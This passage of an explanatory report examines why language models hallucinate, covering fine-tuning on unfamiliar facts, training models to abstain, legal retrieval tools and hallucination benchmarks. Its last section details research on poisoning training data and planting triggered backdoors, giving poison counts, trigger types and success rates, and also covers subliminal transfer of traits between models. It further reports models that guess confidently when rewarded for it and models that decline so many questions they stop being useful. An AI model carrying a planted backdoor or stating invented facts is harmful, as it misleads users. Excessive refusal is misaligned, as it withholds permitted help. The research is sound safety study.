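| "I don't know" | 50 | 34% | 21% | 44% |

With the new labels, the model gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Teaching it true statements had therefore led to more false ones than teaching it to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues favoured an explanation that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others had proposed earlier. A model that has no information about Benedict cannot easily learn why the answer is Hubbard County, but it can more easily learn to give a specific place name whether or not it knows the place.

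### Learning to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea more directly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They reasoned that when a model cannot connect a question to its answer, training should push it towards the best single guess for all such questions. In one multiple-choice experiment, they spread the training answers to familiar questions evenly over A, B, C and D, but split the answers to unfamiliar ones evenly between B and C. The more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each, whatever the right answer.

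In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it did the same for unfamiliar test questions. They then trained a model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on questions chosen regardless of familiarity. That model also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. So teaching a model when to abstain depended on which questions had the label, not only on how many did.

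Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. A random choice among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When abstaining scored −3, guessing was better, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. This experiment provides a small-scale version of the comparison missing from Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. It shows that training rewards can affect whether a model guesses or abstains, but it doesn't show that public test scores shaped today's assistants.

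### Why old facts disappear

Learned guessing explains errors on questions a model could never answer, but it explains less well why PaLM 2-S lost facts it had known. Gekhman returned to this problem with Kaplan and other colleagues in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they trained the model on only the known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

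They then taught the model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely, but with a million new facts, the name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points and the codes by at most 4. If the model had only picked up a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should have done similar damage. With 10,000 facts, names that were partly code did more damage than pure codes and less than name-like places, and the damage grew with their similarity to real names.

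Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which new facts go into the same store as old ones. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for "Greece" as the answer for Milan changes by

change in score = η × answer term × overlap

Here η is the size of each training adjustment, the answer term depends on the countries involved, and the overlap measures how similar the model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan are. A code that overlaps little with Milan leaves the scores for Milan almost unchanged. After enough adjustments, the score for Greece can exceed the score for Italy, and the model gives a wrong answer to a question it used to get right. The formula is approximate, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which kinds of new facts do more damage, but not how much damage they do.

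This is strong evidence against learned guessing as the whole explanation for the lost facts. It doesn't rule it out completely, since a model might learn to guess about things with code-like names without also guessing about Milan. The finding doesn't conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues, because they studied questions whose answers the model didn't know to begin with.

The internal changes are less clear. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of those known facts and new ones. When all the fine-tuning facts of one kind, such as what people had studied, were new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few new facts sharply reduced accuracy if no known facts of the same kind accompanied them. The researchers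 also examined attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words in the text. The model's attention to the person's name fell as errors rose, and a small amount of known material late in training restored it.

Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the forgetting in a tiny network without attention. They attribute the forgetting to the feed-forward layers, which appear to store many of the facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results support this explanation, since training only those layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. The weaker attention that Dang and colleagues saw could still be real, and may result from changes elsewhere in the model.

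### Small models and invented people

DeepSeek-V3 has about 15,000 times as many parameters as Zucchet and colleagues' main model. It was also trained with reinforcement learning, which most of these experiments left out. A larger model might learn the same facts with fewer errors, or detect more often that it hasn't learned one.

Invented facts are useful because no model can have been trained on them before, but they are unusually isolated. A real person's surname, profession and city give clues about one another, and real documents repeat and contradict each other. Gekhman and colleagues used real facts partly because they worried that invented ones would behave differently.

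Some evidence suggests that the direction of the effects carries over. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues found the same trends in models of 7 and 8 billion. The effects may differ in size, however. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak and only 2.6 points below its starting level, a much smaller loss than in their experiment with 8,000 unknown facts.

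Extrapolating to larger models is also risky. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to the BLOOM models and estimated that good accuracy on rare facts would require a model with around a quadrillion parameters. That is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, and the estimate assumes that nothing else about training improves.

### A cause of the error rate and a cause of one error

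Within these limits, the experiments show that several features of training can increase hallucination even when nobody adds deliberately false text. These include removing documents about a fact, giving a model too little capacity or too few passes to learn its data, fine-tuning it on unfamiliar facts until it learns them, and rewarding guesses over abstention. The evidence on singletons is consistent with the theorem but less direct, because those experiments also changed other frequencies.

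Knowing what raised a model's error rate can help explain a single error if there is a second model for comparison. Kaplan and colleagues' Qwen model answered 22.0% of the test questions wrong after training on known and unknown facts, and 4.2% wrong after training on known facts alone. Even if the model trained on both made every error that the other model made, at least (22.0 − 4.2)/22.0, or 81%, of its errors were ones the other did not make. An error picked at random from the model trained on both therefore probably resulted from adding the unknown facts. Asking the other model the same question would give better evidence, although two training runs can also differ by chance.

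This does not identify which of the 8,000 unknown facts was responsible. If the memory account is right, a model forgets where Milan is because many small changes add up, so leaving out any one new fact would usually not restore the right answer. In that case, the training set as a whole can clearly cause the error even though no single document in it does.

DeepSeek-V3 has no such comparison model. Kalai's birthday is probably a rare fact in its training data, which makes a wrong date more likely. But rarity would explain 3 July, 15 June and 1 January equally well, so it cannot be why the model gave one of these dates rather than another.

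## Attempts to remove hallucination by choosing the data

Even full control over the training data would not let a developer stop a model from hallucinating, although the model learns from that data. The developer might delete false text, keep it but label it as false, or make the model answer only from a trusted collection of documents, but these approaches fail in different ways.

### Deleting false text

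Deleting false text from the training data should fix some errors. Suppose one web page wrongly gives a poet's birthday as 3 July and several others give the correct date. If a model learned 3 July from the bad page, deleting that page and retraining the model would probably correct the answer. Deletion should also work for popular misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, because plenty of accurate text would remain.

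If the page with the wrong date were the only one that mentioned the poet, deleting it would leave the model with no date. The model might then guess a wrong date instead of copying one. Developers can't fix a gap in the data by deleting pages, which is why the proof for error-free training text still predicts false statements.

Microsoft's Phi series comes closer than most models to a large trial of carefully chosen training text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja et al., 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text written by other language models made up 40% of the training tokens, and rewritten web pages another 15%. Filtered web pages made up only 15%. The rest was computer code, books and academic material.

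The developers checked this text where they could. They ran synthetic code against tests, and when a question had no reliable answer, they had a model answer it several times and kept the most common answer. Keeping the most common answer removes random slips but preserves any mistake the model makes most of the time. They selected web pages for quality, which does not verify each statement.

Phi-4 was strong at reasoning for its size but poor at recalling facts. It scored 56.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, where OpenAI's larger GPT-4o scored 50.6. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o and 7.6 for its predecessor, Phi-3. The SimpleQA score makes Phi-4 look worse than it is, because the developers taught it to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which lowers the score. The base model scored higher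 than the finished assistant.

A separate experiment gives better evidence about the data. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text and compared it with the medium-sized version of Phi-3, which was also trained on web pages. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on a coding test but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the TriviaQA score was only 7.7 points lower than Phi-3's. The researchers also report that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more.

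These results don't isolate the effect of deleting falsehoods, because the synthetic text also covered different subjects. The developers looked for source passages that would make good reasoning exercises, and an obituary or a list of minor actors is unlikely to qualify. Selecting for quality can therefore remove many rare but true facts, much as Kandpal and colleagues did deliberately when they deleted the documents relevant to their test questions.

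Adding or rewriting text may reduce such gaps more than deleting it. Abdin and colleagues reason that if a fact appears only on web forums, a model will give it a low probability in a conversation with an assistant, so rewriting the fact in the style of such a conversation should make it easier for the model to produce. TriviaQA scores fell less with rewritten web pages, which is consistent with this reasoning, although those pages may also have contained more facts.

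Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when a user asks who someone with a plausible name is. If the person doesn't exist, the developer could not have added a true page about them to the training data. Abdin and colleagues expect a search engine to reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

Some developers can list every text their model was trained on, but those texts can still be false. Trip Venturella released Mr. Chatterbox, a Victorian-style model that he trained entirely on out-of-copyright text from the British Library. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, calls it weak. Victorian books contain the errors of their time, and they don't include the birthday of anyone born after they were written. A known collection does help with tracing, because an investigator who had it could search all of it for a document that supports an answer.

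### Labelling false text as false

Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's summary of their work that ordinary pretraining gives a model only examples of fluent text, with no labels marking sentences as true or false. They argue that such labels would still leave some errors, and they compare the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but if the labels gave each pet's birthday, it could not learn to predict the birthdays of other pets.

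Their argument concerns facts the model has not seen. When a false claim does appear in the training data, a 2026 experiment suggests that a clear warning may not stop the model from learning it as true. Researchers fine-tuned three models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, on documents about invented claims. According to a news account, Qwen's measured belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 92.4%. When the documents warned that the claims were false, it still rose to 88.6%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. These figures are second-hand and depend on how the researchers measured belief, so they are better evidence that warnings can fail than of how often they do.

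The way models learn suggests a possible reason. Suppose a document opens by warning that what follows is untrue, then describes an invented event for 500 words. Training raises the probability of every word in the description, and a user who later asks about the event won't include the warning in the prompt. If this explanation is right, developers would do better to put the denial in each sentence, for example by writing that the event did not happen, because the model would then learn to predict true statements. The Qwen results do not test this idea.

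The problem is hard to avoid because accurate text often repeats false claims to correct them. A fact-checker's article on the April Fool's story that microscopic bees power computers has to retell the story. A developer who deleted every page containing the story would also delete the correction, but a model trained on the article might learn the story better than the correction.

### Answering from a closed collection

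A developer can also keep facts in a separate collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents in the collection that seem relevant to the user's question and adds their text to the prompt. The model then uses that text to write an answer. If a document is wrong, the developer can correct it without retraining the model.

Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims for this design. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its product would answer from reliable sources or not at all. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which now owns Casetext, on more than 200 legal questions.

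They registered their method in advance and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly said that a source supported a statement. This standard is stricter than LexisNexis's promise about linked citations, since a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence next to it.

The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, but they still hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, at 65% of its answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lower hallucination rates, but on more than 60% of the questions it refused to answer or gave no proper support. At least two in five of its remaining answers were hallucinations.

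Cleaning the collection would not prevent some of these errors. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, a decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Lawyers need access to overruled decisions, so *Casey* can't be deleted from the collection. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, which the model presumably made up while writing the answer.

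The model's training can also affect its answer even when the search has found the right text. Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a special rule conflicts with a general one, a model may follow the general rule because that rule appeared far more often in its training data.

The legal tests date from 2024, and the products have probably changed since. HalluHard, a newer test from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, let models search the open web. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, it used 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%.

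Search was especially good at preventing invented sources. On the research questions, Claude's rate of reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7%. Its rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so Claude still often cited a real source for a claim it did not support. Newer models have replaced both models, and the open web is less reliable than a law library, so these figures are not estimates for a current closed system.

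A system could avoid unsupported statements by displaying only the stored passage, but it would then be an ordinary search engine. Removing all factual knowledge from the model and relying entirely on the collection would also be difficult. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for example to work out what an acronym means in context.

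### Teaching a model to decline

Abstention training changes what a model does when it lacks a fact, without changing the facts in its training data. To teach Phi-4 to refuse rather than invent an answer, Abdin and colleagues created example answers and pairs of a better and a worse answer. Training on a pair makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The model attempted fewer and fewer SimpleQA questions as post-training went on.

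This procedure adds training examples, but they teach the model no new facts about the world. The right example also depends on the model. "I don't know" is a good answer to the question about Benedict's county only if the model never learned it. Developers therefore have to test the model before they can write the examples, and even a clean collection of documents can't replace that test.

Users get fewer answers from a model trained to abstain. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors, but it answered fewer than half of the questions. The two models differ in other ways too, so abstention training may not explain the whole change.

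On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B seem to know about the same amount. Each gave a description that matched the right subject for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%.

Declining to answer helps only when the answer would have been wrong, and PaLM 2-S gave fewer correct answers after Gekhman and colleagues trained it to abstain. *KGHaluBench* reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which it describes as too many to be useful. It recommends that models tell the user how to find the answer when they decline.

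### How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates are easy to misread because they do not all divide by the same number. *KGHaluBench* divides hallucinated answers by all questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a different measure for AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models cannot search, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues define the rate as

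hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Correct answers are left out of this calculation. The test's main score does include them:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, an opinion article from spring 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model did not get right, so it gave false answers to about 37% of all questions.

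The table below converts the published figures for several models into shares of all questions. The September 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the October figures from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that omits questions that had become too easy. Most of the shares are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point, and the rates by a few points.

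| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Oct 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
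| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

A model can give fewer wrong answers and still have a higher hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 got 24% of all questions wrong in September 2026, compared with 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus ten months earlier, but its hallucination rate was 73%, compared with 49% for Opus. The newer model answered far more questions correctly but declined to answer a smaller share of the rest.

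Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score in October, 54. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but had a net score of 46 because it gave more wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was no higher than Fable's, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. As recently as March 2026, the record low for hallucination rate was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

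A model that can answer few questions correctly can also have a very low hallucination rate. The lowest rate in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025.

These figures come from difficult questions answered without search, so they probably overstate how often people meet errors in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions, which they acknowledge could favour or disadvantage related models. Among models with published parameters, they found that larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger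 models.

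## Experiments that plant falsehoods and backdoors

The hallucinations described so far can occur without an attacker. Some researchers have simulated attacks by adding false or malicious text to a model's training data and checking how the model behaves. They know what they added and can train a second model without it, so they can identify its effects far more confidently than anyone can with a commercial model.

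### False medical text without a trigger

The simplest attack adds false statements to the training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this with The Pile, a large public collection of training text, poisoning some medical concepts and keeping others as controls. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview of language models in medicine, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

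A benchmark could miss this. If 1% of its questions concerned the poisoned subjects, and the model got an extra 5% of those wrong, the overall score would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

The article's supplement lists how often each medical concept appears in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. A few false pages might do more damage to a rare medicine, because there is less correct text to outweigh them. Most of the mentions come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, so a dataset can get most of its medical content from reputable sources and still be open to poisoning through its other sources.

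A clean model also gives harmful medical answers, so it is hard to trace any one harmful answer to the poison. Suppose that 20% of the clean model's answers were harmful, and 24.8% of the poisoned model's. The poison would then account for only about one in five of the poisoned model's harmful answers. If the 4.8% increase is relative, rather than in percentage points, the poison would account for fewer than one in twenty.

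The effect can also occur without anyone intending it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), a review of security in health systems, points out that inaccurate or outdated information online can bias a model.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares answers with a database of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, although roughly a fifth of the answers it flagged were not harmful. Such a filter can show that an answer conflicts with the database, but not whether the model learned the error or guessed.

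### Gibberish from 250 documents

A backdoor makes the planted behaviour depend on a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data.

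They chose gibberish partly because a base model can produce it without any post-training. To detect it, they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)])

Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

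The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attacker did not need more poisoned documents for the larger model, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues planted other behaviours. One backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Another made a fine-tuned assistant comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often that backdoor worked. The researchers did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the post-training that produces an assistant.

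The figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of how many pages it would take to plant a false claim in ChatGPT, because the planted output was gibberish. Gibberish is not a hallucination, since nobody would mistake it for a plausible statement of fact. It may also be easier to plant, because clean training data doesn't train a model to continue a made-up trigger in any particular way, but it does include many true claims about a well-known person, which would work against a false one.

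### A backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could survive clean post-training. The researchers, from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Every model then went through clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The finished models were agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was a command chosen by the attacker, so this experiment did not plant a false claim either.

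The researchers tried two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, and ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the command.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 replies | Ordinary text, single reply | Rare string, any of 32 replies | Rare string, single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
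| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the paper's headline figure of about 92%, a prompt is a success if at least one of 32 replies contains the command. That measure suits an attacker, who may get many attempts and need only one to work. For someone who asks a question once, the relevant figure is 50.9%.

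The two measures together also show how unevenly the backdoor worked. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command in a single reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 replies would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For the largest model and the rare string, p is 1.8%, which predicts 44%. The observed figure was 10.5%, so the command must have appeared repeatedly for a minority of prompts and not at all for most. Chance during training also affected the results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-reply figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three training runs. A planted behaviour can therefore appear as inconsistently as an ordinary hallucination.

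Models trained without the poison never issued the command. The poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of replies when the trigger was absent, and they did as well as clean models on general tests. If one of these agents issued the command, the poison was almost certainly responsible, because the command was an arbitrary string that a clean model was very unlikely to produce. A wrong birthday is weaker evidence of poisoning, since a clean model could give 3 July by guessing.

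Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant issued the command, and others described the link between trigger and command in prose. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's 32-reply figure was 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the prose. The researchers suggest that the model learned the link as knowledge, which post-training did not correct. If so, a false claim written in prose might also survive post-training, but they did not test this.

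### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference to the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, whereas the attack by Hu and colleagues worked much better on larger models. These findings are compatible. Souly and colleagues mostly increased the training data along with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so their larger models saw the same poison among far more clean text. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of clean text and poison. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and would make larger models more vulnerable when there is no extra dilution.

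The measures also differ. The perplexity test was applied to base models, and every model given 250 documents passed the threshold by a wide margin, so the test could miss differences in how reliably the backdoor worked. Hu and colleagues looked for a precise command from a finished agent, which is harder to produce. Before fine-tuning, when their largest model had not yet learned the format of the test prompts, the rare string produced the command for 0.4% of prompts, even with 32 replies to each.

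The amounts of poison also differed greatly, since the 0.1% share corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as 250. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 replies for 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, it did so for 0.8%. The difference is probably noise, because they trained only one model at each level and more poison should not make an attack weaker.

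Neither group trained a model anywhere near as large as DeepSeek-V3. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. Their results trend in that direction, but the trend is based on only three model sizes, and the largest has less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters.

### False claims on cue

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to planting a hallucination. The researchers used a language model to write poisoned examples, mixed them with 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, and fine-tuned other models on the mixture. They wanted a natural-sounding trigger phrase to make a model state confidently that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The table shows how often this worked.

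| Model | 10 poisoned examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 23% | 44% | 63% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate above 90% with a small number of poisoned examples, which is true for Llama and Mistral but not for Qwen. According to the text, the method also beat two older attacks on Qwen with 100 examples, but in the published results those attacks scored slightly higher, at 47% and 49%. Many of the percentages are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test used about 51 prompts. The differences between methods are therefore less reliable than the general finding that fine-tuning can plant a specific false claim.

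Li and colleagues applied the same method to medical misinformation and report success rates of 86.5% with 100 poisoned examples and 98.2% with 200. These figures are much higher than the 4.8% increase that Alber and colleagues found, but the attacks are very different. With 100 poisoned examples, about one in eleven fine-tuning examples was false, and the test prompts contained the trigger. Someone who can only publish web pages doesn't have that much control over a company's fine-tuning data.

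Removing the false claim was difficult. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the most heavily poisoned Llama model again on clean data, the success rate fell from 98% to 69%. Three other defences left it between 79% and 93%.

Unlike the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, the planted claim recurs, but a user might still not notice that it depends on a trigger. If the trigger is a phrase people ordinarily use when discussing a subject, most people who ask about that subject will see the false claim, and it will look like a consistent factual error.

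### Behaviour that the training text does not show

In the experiments above, someone who read the poisoned documents could see roughly what a model would learn from them. This is not always possible, because a model can generalise to a trigger or a behaviour that never appears in its training data. Researchers call this an inductive backdoor.

Partial generalisation of this kind seems common. The ordinary-text trigger used by Hu and colleagues worked about as well with examples that were absent from the poison (92.0% after supervised fine-tuning) as with examples that were in it (92.2%). *Lilith* (2026) reports that a family of other triggers can activate a backdoor planted with just one, across several datasets and model designs. Souly and colleagues describe research by Bouaziz and others that goes further, in which a model learned responses to particular prompts although the training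 text did not openly contain the prompts or link the responses to them.

The planted behaviour can also spread to other subjects. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger, then tested for harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance, with and without the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning did not always confine the behaviour to the trigger, and the researchers had to change the training method to do so. If such a model gave a bad answer about another subject, a search of the fine-tuning data for that subject would find nothing.

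### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

The most extreme example is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described it in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The Spanish news agency EFE describes the main experiment in *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. The researchers gave one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, a liking for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained another copy, the student, on the numbers alone. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

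Harmful traits could pass between models too. Student models trained on numbers generated by a badly behaved teacher model sometimes encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

A theorem from the original work helps to explain why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with identical parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. For some input, let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

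student's change = η × JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. It moves at least slightly toward the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects its outputs on that input. If the student had started with different parameters, the difference between the two models' outputs would no longer be JΔ, and the guarantee would not hold.

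*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version of the experiment with small networks. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same starting parameters learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, but the copying can change how it classifies digits because both kinds of output use the same internal layers.

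*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), which extends the idea to quantum models, points out that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the first step near the shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, and the student may drift in directions unrelated to the trait. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the effect, so the student's answers may not change noticeably.

Later experiments suggest that this limitation matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None picked up the teacher's preference when the researchers trained all of its parameters. The effect appeared with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, though it also depended on the training algorithm. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how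 its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies to GPT-4.1.

Accounts also differ on how the numbers carry a preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as a nearly random network that turns each prompt into arbitrary statistical patterns in the numbers. A student can learn the preference from these patterns only if its internal structure links the patterns to the preference in the same way as the teacher's. On this view, prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar lists of numbers, even though the animals are similar.

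Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they chose, such as a liking for owls, were simple. Their experiment does not show that a false claim, such as a wrong birthday, could pass between models in the same way. The condition that both models share a starting model is realistic, though, because developers often train models on the outputs of related ones, as DeepSeek did when it used a model from the R1 series to improve V3. If V3 inherited a trait through unrelated text, searching that text for words connected with the trait would not reveal it.

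### From planted errors to unexplained ones

These experiments measure how often an attack works once somebody has carried it out. To judge whether an unexplained error was planted, an investigator also needs to know how common such attacks are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker had planted 3 July as the birthday of one in every 100,000 people whose birthdays a model does not know, and that the model gives the planted date 90% of the time. For everyone else, it guesses evenly among 365 dates. If the model says 3 July, then

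odds that the date was planted ≈ (1/100,000) × 0.9 ÷ (1/365) ≈ 1/300

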